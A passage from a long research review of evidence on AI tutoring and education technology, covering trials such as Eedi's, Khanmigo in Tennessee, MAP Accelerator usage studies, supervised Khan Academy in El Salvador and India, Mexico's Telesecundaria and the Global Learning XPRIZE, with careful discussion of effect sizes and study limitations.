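This result is disappointing, but it doesn't show that the tutoring failed. Ten weekly lessons add up to five or six hours, and students spent only part of that time with a tutor. In the American districts that Bhatt and colleagues studied, 17 hours of human tutoring raised scores by 0.055 SD. At that rate, five or six hours would add about 0.02 SD, far too little for the trial to detect. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the plan for the trial, assumes that students' earlier scores would explain half of the variation in their later ones. If that was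 right and students dropped out evenly across the groups, the comparison of AI tutoring with no tutoring had a margin of error of roughly ±0.12 SD. The result rules out a large effect, but not one as large as that of most mathematics software.

Girls with a tutor, whether human or AI, tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls without one. Boys with a tutor did worse than boys without one, especially if the tutor was human. The researchers suggest that some boys may take a conversation after every mistake as a sign of failure, and that text chat may suit confident readers and writers. But dividing the students by sex widens an already wide margin of error, so the difference between girls and boys may be due to chance.

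A smaller experiment at the University of Cambridge found that human teachers did better than an AI tutor. *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes the design. Students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college attempted eight mathematics questions that the researchers had deliberately made too hard for them. The researchers randomly assigned them to have one-to-one help from a teacher, access to a simplified version of Khanmigo, or access to the internet without AI. Both the teacher and the AI gave hints but left students to solve the questions themselves.

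Students with a teacher solved the most problems, according to *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报 on the results for 149 students. In the second of the two 20-minute rounds, students with an AI tutor reported trying harder than those with a teacher. Afterwards, 5.8% of the students with a teacher felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI and 32% of those searching the web. The groups did not differ in how willing they were to take on more hard problems.

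The experiment measured how well students did while they had help, so it cannot show who learned more. The two can differ, since the Turkish students did best in practice while using a tool that taught them nothing extra. For a place without teachers, the experiment's most useful finding may be that students working alone with the AI were less stressed than those who could only search the web.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) similarly found that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The AI tool struggled to give good feedback, according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026). These findings differ from Eedi's, perhaps because Eedi's platform gives its AI the exact misconception to discuss and has an expert ready to rewrite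 poor messages.

### Giving students a reason to use the help

If students learn from an AI tutor only when they use it to think, a school might design the work so that copying answers doesn't help them. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this idea in March 2026 with more than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. For one lesson, the students practised mathematics on NUMI, a platform with short videos, problems and worked solutions. The researchers randomly assigned whether each student had an AI tutor and whether they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. About a week later, the students took a short test on topics they had practised and topics they had not.

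The rule led students to complete 4.62 more practice questions on the first exercise, but they got only 1.23 more right, so most of the extra attempts were wrong. The rule alone did not clearly improve their results on the later test.

Students with the AI tutor completed about one question fewer on the first exercise and spent 1.64 minutes longer on each question. But after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right, especially if they had to give three correct answers in a row. Under this rule, a student who lets the AI solve one problem still has to solve the next one alone.

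A week later, among students under the rule, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher than those without on the question about the first exercise. They did no better on the matching question about material they had not practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice. The gain was small, but the whole lesson raised scores by only about as much. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* overstates the certainty of this finding. The gain was only marginally significant, it appeared in one of several combinations the researchers examined, and students with AI did not score significantly higher overall.

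The comparison was strict because the other students had the same videos, problems and solutions. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) reports that in a longer Tennessee trial with a similar comparison, students who had Khanmigo did no better than those who practiced with Khan Academy alone. The rule about three correct answers is inexpensive and needs no AI expertise, so other developers could easily try it.

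### Why the results differ

Walker and colleagues at Stanford have produced the broadest review of this research. By the end of June 2026 they had found 52 papers with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in their previous review, and 42 of the 52 concerned tools for students. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. Most of the recent studies took place in universities, many with fewer than 250 students, and none shows whether gains last. Walker and colleagues sort and describe the results without averaging them, which is sensible because the studies measure such different things.

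The main trials differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | What the other students had | How researchers measured learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Notes and textbook | Exam in the same lesson | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided GPT-4 | Notes and textbook | Exam in the same lesson | −0.01 SD |
| Kestin and colleagues | A class with instructors | Test straight after the lesson | At least 0.6 SD |
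| Contractor and Reyes | Reading and web search | Short test a week later | 0.21 SD |
| Harrison and colleagues | Their own revision | Researcher-made test after four weeks | 0.33 SD |
| Chung and colleagues | The same tutor, problems in fixed order | Certification exam after five months | 0.15 SD |
| Second Eedi trial | Videos and practice questions | Standardised test after about ten weeks | None detected |
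| Liu and colleagues | The same course without the tutor | Final grades | −0.37 SD |

Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on tasks about how to combine words and pictures in teaching. Some students got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others got encouragement and hints first. Those who saw the answer immediately did better on a later test, although the others made more effort and felt more encouraged. This result conflicts with many designers' assumption that a good tutor must withhold answers, which the Turkish trial seems to support.

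The two findings are compatible if it matters when students get the answer. Cao's students received feedback on work they had already submitted, whereas the Turkish students could ask before they had tried anything. But Walker and colleagues also describe a trial that required university students to attempt a task before using AI, and it found no significant benefit. Withholding answers probably prevents the worst misuse but teaches nothing by itself. Eedi's tutors saw that it can also make students lose patience when they get yet another question.

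Giving a tutor information about the problem may matter more than making it withhold answers. The Harvard tutor had instructors' solutions, the guided tutor in Turkey had teachers' notes on common mistakes, and Eedi's had the misconception behind each wrong answer. By contrast, a trial with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 found that they learned no more from a chatbot with added prompts about motivation and study strategies than from ordinary ChatGPT. Good material cannot be the whole explanation, because students who used the guided tutor in Turkey still gained nothing in the exam.

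The kind of test explains more of the spread in results, as it did for intelligent tutoring systems. The largest gains in the table come from narrow tests that researchers wrote to match the lesson, while the only standardised test shows no gain. Chung's certification exam falls between these two kinds of test, since it was separate from the daily exercises but covered the subject of the course. The kind of test doesn't explain the harm in Turkey, because that exam was also close to the lesson and should have favoured the AI's results.

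Longer trials have mostly found smaller gains, but they also tend to use broader tests, and there are too few long trials to tell whether the length or the tests explain the difference. Less supervision may also explain it. Contractor and Reyes watched their students in a room, and Kestin's students had to finish a set lesson, while the students in Liu's trial could rely on the tutor or neglect the course for a whole semester.

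More accurate models may not be enough to improve these results. GPT-4 solved the Turkish practice problems correctly only about half the time, and current models would get nearly all of them right. But GPT-4 also produced the largest gain in the table once instructors had supplied the solutions, and the AI in the second Eedi trial, almost three years later, still did not raise standardised scores. A more accurate model removes one source of harm and gives more trustworthy explanations, but it is also better at doing a student's homework.

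### Larger trials under way

In both Eedi trials, an expert read every message before the student did. The results therefore show what an AI can do with expert supervision, which a country without enough teachers could not provide. Groot told The 74 that this kind of supervision is expensive and "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI talks to them directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong. The trial could show whether the AI still matches human tutors' earlier results when nobody edits its messages, and whether students put up with its questions when nobody is there to cut the questioning short.

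*Bridging the Gap*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes what may be the same trial. The trial tests an Eedi platform where the AI starts a conversation after a wrong answer and a human tutor joins if the student asks for one. It focuses on children from poor families and compares the platform with schools' usual practice. The researchers planned for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

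Both choices limit what the trial can show. Eedi already claims that its ordinary platform, without AI chats, adds two months of progress a year, so students could gain compared with usual practice even if the AI contributed nothing. A trial designed to detect 0.2 SD could also easily miss the smaller gains typical of mathematics software. Eedi is also planning an American trial with Imagine Learning, a company that sells lessons and software to schools. The most informative design would compare the same platform with and without an unsupervised AI tutor for a full year, and end with a standardised test.

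The software keeps changing while researchers test it. Google moved LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models after the first Eedi trial began, and now tells anyone who wants to repeat the trial to use Gemini. Harrison and colleagues suggest keeping up with such changes by running a series of many small randomised trials. Each would be less conclusive than a large trial, but a school could at least see whether a gain reappears in the next version.

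These British trials add AI to lessons in schools that already function. The trials in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone are closer to the conditions where teacher shortages are most severe.

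## Whether students use an AI tutor when they have one

The Harvard students in Kestin's trial had to finish a set lesson with their AI tutor, and Eedi's platform started a conversation whenever a student made a mistake. In most schools that buy an AI tutor, it is available alongside the exercises, and students decide whether to open it. If few do, the school will benefit much less than it would expect from these trials, however good the tutor's explanations are.

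### The 5 percent problem

Companies that sell practice software often publish results only for students who used it as much as the company recommends. In August 2022, Khan Academy and NWEA, which publishes the MAP tests, announced results for MAP Accelerator, a mathematics program they had built together. NWEA's *Students Who Use Math Tool for 30 Minutes per Week Achieve Better-than-Projected* (2022) reports that students who used the program for at least 30 minutes a week made greater gains than expected, with an effect of 0.26 SD. Laurence Holt points out in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* that only 4.7% of the students in the study had used it that much. He found similar claims for three rival products, with effects of 0.14 to 0.22 SD among a similarly small share of students.

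Suppose a district buys a program for 1,000 students, and the 50 who use it as recommended finish the year 0.26 SD ahead of students who hardly touched it. Even if the program caused the whole difference, and did nothing for the other 950, giving it to all 1,000 students would raise their average by only 0.05 × 0.26, or 0.013 SD. But the 50 are probably keener than their classmates or have better-organised teachers. If they would have finished 0.20 SD ahead anyway, the program added 0.06 SD for them and 0.003 SD on average across all 1,000, though the company could still advertise the 0.26 SD difference.

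Khan Academy's researchers could not assign students at random, so they sorted more than 181,000 of them by how much they had used the program, according to Fordham Institute's *Accelerating math achievement through customized practice*. In a later brief, Khan Academy (2023) called the results "only weak causal evidence".

The heaviest users may also be the students who need the least help. A study of Zearn, another mathematics program, in Washington, DC, found that its heaviest users tended to come from richer parts of the city. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern. Holt suggests that some programs suit strong students better by accident. One seventh grader clicked on every answer because she did not know what "isolate the variable" meant and the program gave her no way to look it up. In another class, students avoided the explanatory videos because the program counted them as hints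 and took points off.

### What ordinary users gain

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), by Taryn Eames and colleagues, gives a better estimate of what the program does for a typical class. It uses three years of records for more than 200,000 students in districts that had bought MAP Accelerator. To keep a student's own enthusiasm out of the calculation, the researchers replaced each student's practice time with the average for the rest of the class, such as the other 29 students in a class of 30 (explained by Yamkovenko, one of the researchers, in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*). They then compared the same teachers' classes in years with more and less practice.

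Classes typically used the program for 10 to 15 minutes a week. Practising for about 11 minutes a week, or 6.6 hours a year, raised scores by 0.031 SD compared with no practice, which is 0.0047 SD per hour. Gains rose roughly in line with practice time, so the recommended 30 minutes a week, about 18 hours a year, should add 0.085 SD. That is a third of the 0.26 SD in the earlier study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one included students who practised for more than 30 minutes, but much of the 0.26 SD was probably due to existing differences between heavy users and other students.

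Two of the study's five authors work for Khan Academy. The study was not randomised, so a school that increased practice may also have improved its mathematics teaching in other ways that year. Reading scores did not rise with mathematics practice, which makes a general improvement in teaching less likely but does not rule out a change specific to mathematics, such as a new textbook.

Khan Academy cites the same study as evidence of gains of 0.09 to 0.18 SD (Grimaldi, in *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*). Those gains are for students who practise 30 minutes more a week or master 60 more skills a year. A school that uses the program as most schools do should expect a gain of about 0.03 SD.

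Low use is not inevitable. Khan Academy (2025) reports that in Newark, New Jersey, the share of students who practised for the recommended time rose from about 50% to over 70% in a year. Yamkovenko says teachers and schools usually decide how much time students spend on the platform. Holt cites a Harvard study of the rival program DreamBox that reached a similar conclusion.

### The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee

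A school can set aside time for practice, but students still choose whether to talk to a chatbot while they work. Oreopoulos and Low measured both in 18 middle schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students there who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight led by a specialist or class teacher. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its chatbot, Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools already included some practice software without a chatbot.

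Khan Academy set exercises to match each student's MAP results. Khanmigo appeared as a chat button beside the exercise, with suggested questions to click on, and gave hints instead of answers.

Students in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week on average. The timetable allowed more than two hours, but schools cut or cancelled sessions for tests, assemblies and staff absences. Among students still attending the sessions, practice reached 45 minutes a week in the second year.

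| Effect on MAP mathematics scores over a school year | First year | Second year | Both years combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of assignment | 0.020 SD | 0.084 SD | 0.062 SD |
| Estimated effect of full participation | 0.024 SD | 0.142 SD | 0.089 SD |

The effect of assignment in the first year is indistinguishable from zero, and the effect for the years combined is only marginally significant. The difference between the years could be due to chance.

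The two rows differ because students who catch up leave the remedial sessions. By spring 2026 about two in five students in the chosen grades had left. The effect of assignment still includes them, because dropping them would remove many of the students who had improved most. Oreopoulos and Low estimated the effect on students who kept attending by scaling up the effect of assignment according to the share still in the sessions. This estimate is too high if students who left still benefited from what they had learned there.

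In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers the figure of 0.14. He describes it as the gain among students who stayed in the sessions all year, but the researchers deliberately avoided comparing only those students. He is right that the comparison was demanding, because most of the other students also had practice software.

One weakness is that the study used MAP tests both to set the exercises and to measure the results, so the practice may have suited the test unusually well. The researchers also plan to report scores on Tennessee's state examination, which has no link to the platform.

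### What students wrote to the chatbot

For the second year, the researchers matched records of 563 students' messages to Khanmigo with about 100,000 attempts at exercises. 96% of the students wrote to it at least once, but the median student used it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Each session ran from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. When students used it after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

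| Kind of message | Share of all messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested question | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off the subject, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

These figures may understate students' effort. Khanmigo asks a lot of questions, and some, like "What is 6 × 8?", need only a short answer. Many mistakes are slips that students can correct on their own. Students also sat in a small group with an adult they could ask instead. Still, they seldom asked the chatbot the kind of question it is supposed to handle better than older software.

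### Why practice probably deserves most of the credit

Oreopoulos and Low think the gains came mainly from regular practice at the right level. They estimate that each hour on the platform added 0.0072 SD. Eames and colleagues found 0.0047 SD per hour for the average class without Khanmigo, and 0.0086 for classes that were especially good at turning practice time into mastered skills. The Tennessee figure falls between the two, so practice without the chatbot could explain it, but its margin of error is wide enough that the chatbot could also have contributed.

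Among the students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered one more skill a week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Students who chatted more also scored slightly higher, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered. This doesn't rule out a benefit from chatting, because if a conversation with Khanmigo helps a student master a skill, accounting for mastered skills hides that benefit.

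The best evidence is how little students used the chatbot. Whatever a good conversation is worth, most students had few of them.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot, Khanmigo, from that of the practice and personalised exercises, because the same students got all three. Measuring Khanmigo's own effect would require a third group that used Khan Academy without it.

### Two trials of an AI reading tutor

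In Tennessee, an adult made sure that students practised. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) shows how little may happen when schools set aside time for software but do not make sure that children use it. The researchers tested an AI reading tutor with 355 young children in two American districts. All of them were supposed to use it for at least two half-hour sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. Some were randomly chosen to work in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

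| | After-school programme | During the school day |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 174, grades 1–5 | 181, grades 1–3 |
| Helpers | Programme staff | Middle-school students |
| Children without a helper who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Their average use, including those who never used it | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a helper | About 1 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
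| Extra use over the whole trial | About 22 minutes | About 98 minutes |

Children with a helper also read 71% more stories in one district and 80% more in the other, even though the helpers spent about half of each session talking with them, which left less time for the software. But the children had been reading so little that the increases were tiny in absolute terms, and their reading scores did not improve.

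Children without a helper used the tutor in only four or five weeks on average, and in those weeks they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26 in the other. This suggests that many planned sessions never took place or that children spent them on something else, which better software would not solve. Among these children, weaker readers and those in special education were the least likely to use the tutor, although the researchers suggest that teachers may have deliberately given some of them other work.

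Susanna Loeb, one of the researchers, told LA School Report for its article *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that the biggest finding about AI tutors is that "the take-up is very low". The company behind Amira, a popular AI reading tutor, replied that extensive research shows AI tutoring can work when schools implement it well. The article links this claim to Kulik and Fletcher's review of older tutoring software, which left out trials where schools ran the program badly.

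### Khan Academy changes course

Three years after promising every student a personal tutor, Sal Khan said of Khanmigo, "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." He was speaking to the news site Chalkbeat in April 2026, in an interview republished as WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which he said some will do but most won't. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief academic officer, also said she was not yet seeing a revolution in education, according to Meyer's *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*.

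Khan later objected that people had taken the interview to mean that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he says that only the first version fell short of his hopes, and that it behaved like a human tutor for students who engaged with it. He thinks the problem was that students had to realise they needed help and know how to ask for it. A student who does not understand why 1/2 + 1/3 is not 2/5 may not know what to ask.

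Khan Academy has therefore built Khanmigo into the exercises, where it now prompts students to explain how they reached an answer, though they can still decline. Khan Academy says about 5,100 students in five districts tried the new version in 2025–26, and it announced in *Learning in the Open* that all its partner districts would get it in summer 2026.

Khan Academy also ran about 20 experiments on Khanmigo between October 2025 and April 2026. The most successful gave the chatbot a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers. Khan Academy reports that this made students 3.4% more likely to get the next problem right without help after a chat. Offering to review earlier skills that the student had not mastered raised that likelihood by 2.7%, while adding sample problems to the chatbot's instructions had no effect. The experiments covered hundreds of thousands of conversations,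 so even small differences are probably real. But they measured only how students did on the next problem, and only students who were already talking to Khanmigo, so they do not show how to get other students to start.

### Whether better design would raise use

Optimists can reply that schools have mostly tried a text box that waits for students, and that later tutors will speak aloud, remember each child and start conversations. Oreopoulos and Low agree that these features might help, but nobody has yet shown that they do over a whole school year.

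The Tennessee trial included a small test of this idea. On 29 January 2026, midway through the second year, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically soon after each page loaded. The researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, even after mistakes. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and students had already had months to get used to ignoring the chatbot. An open window is also easier to ignore than a direct question about one's own mistake. The result is evidence against the easiest fix, but it can't be used to predict how well the full redesign will work.

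NUMI, the platform that Oreopoulos and colleagues tested in the same district, does more to engage students. A student who is unsure how to start can click for help and choose between two first steps, one of them based on a common misconception. The help button then disappears until the student has attempted two more questions. After a mistake, the AI can take the student through the problem one step at a time. But students' gain a week later was small and uncertain. The practice also took up only one lesson, so nobody knows whether students would still cooperate after six months. Eedi's tutor also started conversations, for ten weeks, but standardised scores did not rise.

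Giving an AI tutor a voice may not be enough to get students to use it. Amira listens to children read aloud, and LA School Report describes a boy in New Mexico who looked at the screen and refused to try it. He is only one child, but it isn't clear that voice or memory would help a student who would rather not do mathematics. One Tennessee student told Khanmigo that there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong.

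The evidence for supervision is much stronger. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a randomised trial in India, which Grimaldi says covered about 5,500 students in 74 schools. All the schools had Khan Academy, and some also got a person on site to make sure students used it. Practice rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

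The extra practice adds up to about 21 hours, which would raise scores by only about 0.1 SD at the rate Eames and colleagues found in America. The supervisors may also have made the practice more productive, or Indian students may have had more to gain from each hour. A school that cannot find a mathematics teacher may find it easier to hire a supervisor.

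## Whether technology has worked where teachers are absent or poorly trained

The supervisors in the Indian trial of Khan Academy got students to practise far more, and scores rose a great deal. But no group got extra lessons from a teacher instead, so the trial does not show how much a school that cannot find a mathematics teacher would lose by using a supervisor instead. Researchers in El Salvador made that comparison in 2018.

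### Software and teachers side by side

Büchel, Jakob and colleagues (2021), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Teachers and Learning Software*, describe a trial in Morazán, a poor rural district. Sixth graders there correctly answered 57% of questions on first- and second-grade material, while third graders in Switzerland correctly answered 85%. Schools cancelled about a quarter of ordinary lessons, mainly because teachers were absent.

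The researchers randomly assigned classes in grades 3 to 6 to one of three kinds of extra mathematics lesson or to none. The extra lessons ran for 90 minutes twice a week for six months. In one kind, a teacher taught without computers and grouped the children by ability. In the other two, each child worked through Khan Academy videos and exercises on a laptop that did not need the internet. A teacher ran one kind of software lesson and a supervisor ran the other. The supervisors had no teaching qualification and were told not to help with the mathematics.

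| Extra lessons | Adult in charge | Effect of assignment, compared with schools outside the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching without software | Teacher | 0.15 SD |
| Khan Academy | Supervisor | 0.21 SD |
| Khan Academy | Teacher | 0.24 SD |

All three groups got the same amount of extra time, so time cannot explain why the software lessons did better, though chance might. Among lessons run by a teacher, the difference between those with and without software was only marginally significant. Software lessons run by a supervisor did not differ significantly from teacher-run lessons without software. It is safer to conclude that software with a supervisor was very unlikely to be much worse than these teachers.

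The children's absolute gains are less certain. Classes in the same schools that got no extra lessons also finished 0.14 SD ahead of classes in other schools. Büchel and colleagues think children passed on what they had learned to their friends. If children in the programme's schools instead just tried harder on the final test, the true effects would be about 0.08 and 0.10 SD for the software lessons and almost nothing for the teachers' lessons. Two of the researchers were the unpaid president and vice-president of the charity that ran the lessons.

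The supervised classes almost test whether software can stand in for a teacher where none can be hired, but the children still had their ordinary lessons, even if those were often cancelled.

### What the teachers knew

All the teachers the charity hired had a university degree and an official certificate to teach mathematics in these grades. After the trial, the researchers gave the same test on the primary syllabus to these teachers and to a representative sample of the district's regular teachers.

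| Questions from | Hired teachers, correct answers | Regular teachers, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 2 and 3 | 75% | 56% |
| Grade 4 | 75% | 56% |
| Grade 5 | 66% | 43% |
| Grade 6 | 54% | 30% |

The children's results followed a similar pattern. Those taught with software did better than those taught without it mainly in grades 5 and 6, where the difference ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 SD. These figures are rough, because each kind of lesson had only about ten classes per grade. But the pattern makes sense, since a teacher who gets half of the sixth-grade questions wrong would struggle to teach sixth grade, and recorded explanations are no less accurate in higher grades.

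Class size mattered too. In a class of 27, teaching without software had no effect, while supervised software had an effect of 0.17 SD. Classes in Morazán averaged about 19 children. Many schools with severe teacher shortages have classes two or three times that size, and would need proportionally more laptops for each class.

Büchel and colleagues estimate that a teacher would have to get 88% of the questions right to match supervised software, which only about one in eleven regular teachers could do. This estimate depends on the small and uncertain difference of 0.06 SD between the two kinds of lesson, so it is better evidence that most of these teachers fell short than that the threshold is exactly 88%.

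Subject knowledge is also only part of good teaching. Studies in Peru, Pakistan and East Africa found that students learn about 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations (SD) more in a year when their teacher's knowledge is one SD higher. A ministry that raised its teachers' knowledge by one SD, which would be very hard, should expect only a modest gain in any one year, though the gains might build up over a child's schooling.

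Software can also be used to teach teachers. Brunetti, Büchel and colleagues (2021), in *Inadequate Teacher Content Knowledge and What to Do About It*, tested a five-month course that combined software with monthly workshops for teachers in the same district. The course raised the teachers' mathematics scores by 0.29 SD, but most of that gain had disappeared a year later.

In Morazán, children learned hardly any more from software lessons run by teachers than from those run by supervisors. This could mean that software makes teachers unnecessary, but these teachers may have known too little to add much. In an early American trial of geometry software, an experienced teacher's students did far better than those of two newcomers, which suggests that stronger teachers might have made more difference in Morazán. The software was also less effective in geometry and measurement than in arithmetic.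 Children learn to measure partly by handling a ruler, and it was not the supervisors' job to hand out rulers and explain how to use them.

### When software replaced better lessons

A trial in Gujarat, India, had the opposite result. Linden (2008), in *Complement or Substitute?*, tested mathematics software in schools run by Gyan Shala, an organisation for poor families whose children would otherwise attend bad public schools or none. Its teachers were local women who had finished at least tenth grade but would not have qualified for a government post. Gyan Shala gave them lesson scripts divided into 15-minute blocks, supplied the books and checked their work closely.

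The software ran on old, donated computers. Two children shared a screen split down the middle, one using the keyboard and the other the mouse, and they did different exercises on roughly that day's topic. The teacher only switched the machines on and told children when to change places.

| | Software during school | Software before or after school |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 23, in smaller towns and villages | 37, in more urban areas |
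| What it replaced | About a third of the three-hour school day | Nothing |
| Duration | Half a school year | A school year |
| Effect on mathematics | −0.57 SD | 0.28 SD |

The same program therefore did great harm when it replaced lessons and probably helped when children used it in addition to them, though the gain was statistically significant under only one of Linden's two methods of calculation. Weaker and older pupils gained most, by 0.4 to 0.69 standard deviations.

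The two versions ran in different years and places, so the contrast between them is not experimental. Gyan Shala had planned to use the software outside school hours both times, but in the first year local managers put it into the school day. But each version had its own randomly chosen comparison schools, and a loss of 0.57 SD is hard to explain except by the loss of teaching. The test was Gyan Shala's own and covered what its lessons taught, so the measured loss was probably larger than it would have been on a broader test.

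The children who used the software during school had a teacher but spent part of the day with a program, which is the arrangement that the most ambitious claim about AI describes. The software did worse than teachers with little education. Those teachers followed a carefully planned course, so having poorly qualified teachers did not mean the children were poorly taught. A country with many untrained teachers could give them scripts like Gyan Shala's, and it should compare any software it considers with that option as well as with the lessons those teachers give now.

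Linden's software was primitive and did not adapt to the child, so modern software might have done less harm. Khan Academy in Morazán let children start well below their grade and move at their own speed, which is hard for a teacher to arrange in a mixed-level class.

### Television schools that lasted

Mexico's Telesecundaria, a network of television schools for grades 7 to 9, is one of the largest and longest-running attempts to teach without enough teachers. It opened in 1968, around the time El Salvador began televised lessons, and survived while the systems in El Salvador and American Samoa collapsed. Ordinary Mexican secondary schools have a different teacher for each subject, but in a television school one adult supervises every subject while specialists explain the material on screen.

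The Christian Science Monitor's *Mexico's answer to tight school budgets* describes one of these schools in the mountains of Tlaxcala in 2004, when nearly 1.3 million students attended such schools. Students watched 15-minute recorded lessons in six subjects a day. After each lesson, they spent half an hour going over it in workbooks with the adult in the room, so two-thirds of the school day depended on that adult and the workbook. The arrangement suits a shortage of specialists because each class needs one capable adult rather than a specialist in every subject. Most of the world's secondary-school teacher shortage is of this kind.

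Without television schools, many rural children would have had no secondary school. *Secondary Schools with Televised Lessons* (Navarro-Sola, 2021) compared places that got these schools at different times between 1968 and 2000. For every new school per 50 children, ten more students enrolled. Each extra year of education they gained as a result raised their adult income by 12.5% to 13.9%, partly because more of them had jobs. Navarro-Sola and Raissa Fabregas later combined this work with a separate study by Fabregas in *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations*, which again finds significant benefits in the labour market.

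These are the effects of going to a television school rather than, in most cases, leaving education after primary school. They strongly support the claim that technology can help where schools cannot hire specialist teachers. But they also include the effects of everything else a school provides, such as a building, a timetable, classmates and a certificate, so it is impossible to say how much of the extra income came from the broadcasts.

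In *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education*, Borghesan and Vasey (2024) compared television schools with ordinary secondary schools. This comparison is harder because children in the two kinds of school differ in many ways, and some families may choose the one that suits their child best. After allowing for this, they estimate that the average student would learn significantly more mathematics and Spanish in a year at a television school. This is surprising, since ordinary schools have more specialised staff. The study was not a randomised trial, and the result depends on how well the statistical model handles families' choices. If the estimate is right, a good teacher's recorded lesson, followed by practice with a generalist teacher, taught students more than many Mexican subject teachers did on their own.

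China later tried something similar on a larger scale. In the early 2000s the government began sending recorded lectures by some of its best teachers to rural schools by satellite, in a programme that reached more than 100 million students. The rural schools kept their own teachers, who used the recordings in class. The economists Nicola Bianchi, Yi Lu and Hong Song compared people who were exposed to the programme at school with people it reached too late or not at all. The exposed group did better academically and later at work, and the differences were still visible up to ten years after the programme began. The schools also got new equipment, so the lectures may not account for all of the gains.

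Both countries used technology to explain the material and kept an adult to do the rest. Neither the broadcasts nor the recordings could respond to a student, which weakens the argument that earlier technology failed because it was not interactive. A government without reliable internet therefore has an option that is cheaper than a chatbot and has a long record.

### Tablets with no teacher

The Global Learning XPRIZE, a $15 million competition, went much further in removing teachers. From late 2017 to early 2019, nearly 3,000 children in about 170 remote villages in Tanzania had tablets with software from one of five finalists. The programs taught reading, writing and arithmetic in Swahili. Most of the children had never been to school. An adult in each village looked after the tablets and a solar charging station but did not teach.

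More than 90% of the children could not read a single word of Swahili at the start. After 15 months, that share had fallen by about half. Two of the finalists, the British non-profit onebillion and a program called Kitkit School, shared the main prize.

Some of the children would have learned to read a few words anyway as they grew older, so this before-and-after figure exaggerates the tablets' effect. Still, some children with no school began to read, a gain that One Laptop per Child did not achieve for children already in school. One likely reason is that the Tanzanian tablets contained lessons in a fixed order, from letters to words and from counting to addition, whereas the Peruvian laptops mostly offered tools to explore. Nearly half of the Tanzanian children still could not read a word after more than a year, so tablets alone were far from replacing a good school.

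Nicola Pitchford, a psychologist at the University of Nottingham, tested onebillion's mathematics program in a more ordinary setting, an urban primary school in Malawi. Her trial included 318 children in the school's first three years. For half an hour a day over eight weeks, some used the program, some used tablets without it and the rest had their usual lessons. Class teachers ran the sessions, and a development charity provided technical help.

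Children who used the mathematics program learned more than both other groups in the second and third years of school, but not in the first. One of those groups used tablets for other activities, so the gains were not just a response to an exciting new device. Pitchford measured most of the learning on the tablets, which may have favoured children who had practised that way, although the third-year pupils also did better on paper. A longer trial by the charity Imagine Worldwide later found that onebillion's software also improved reading. In Malawi the tablets supplemented a teacher with a very large class, so these trials provide little evidence about children who have no teacher.

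### What the staff did at Mindspark

Mindspark, an Indian program, is probably the most cited success for adaptive software in a poor country. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (*Disrupting Education?*, 2016) tested it at after-school centres in Delhi with about 600 students, mostly from government middle schools. A lottery decided who could attend for free. After four and a half months, the lottery winners were ahead of the losers by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi.

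Many of these students were several grades behind and could not understand the syllabus taught at school. Mindspark tested each student and began at that student's level. Students far below their grade gained about as much as stronger ones, but the gain was larger relative to their usual progress, because the weakest students had been learning almost nothing in school.

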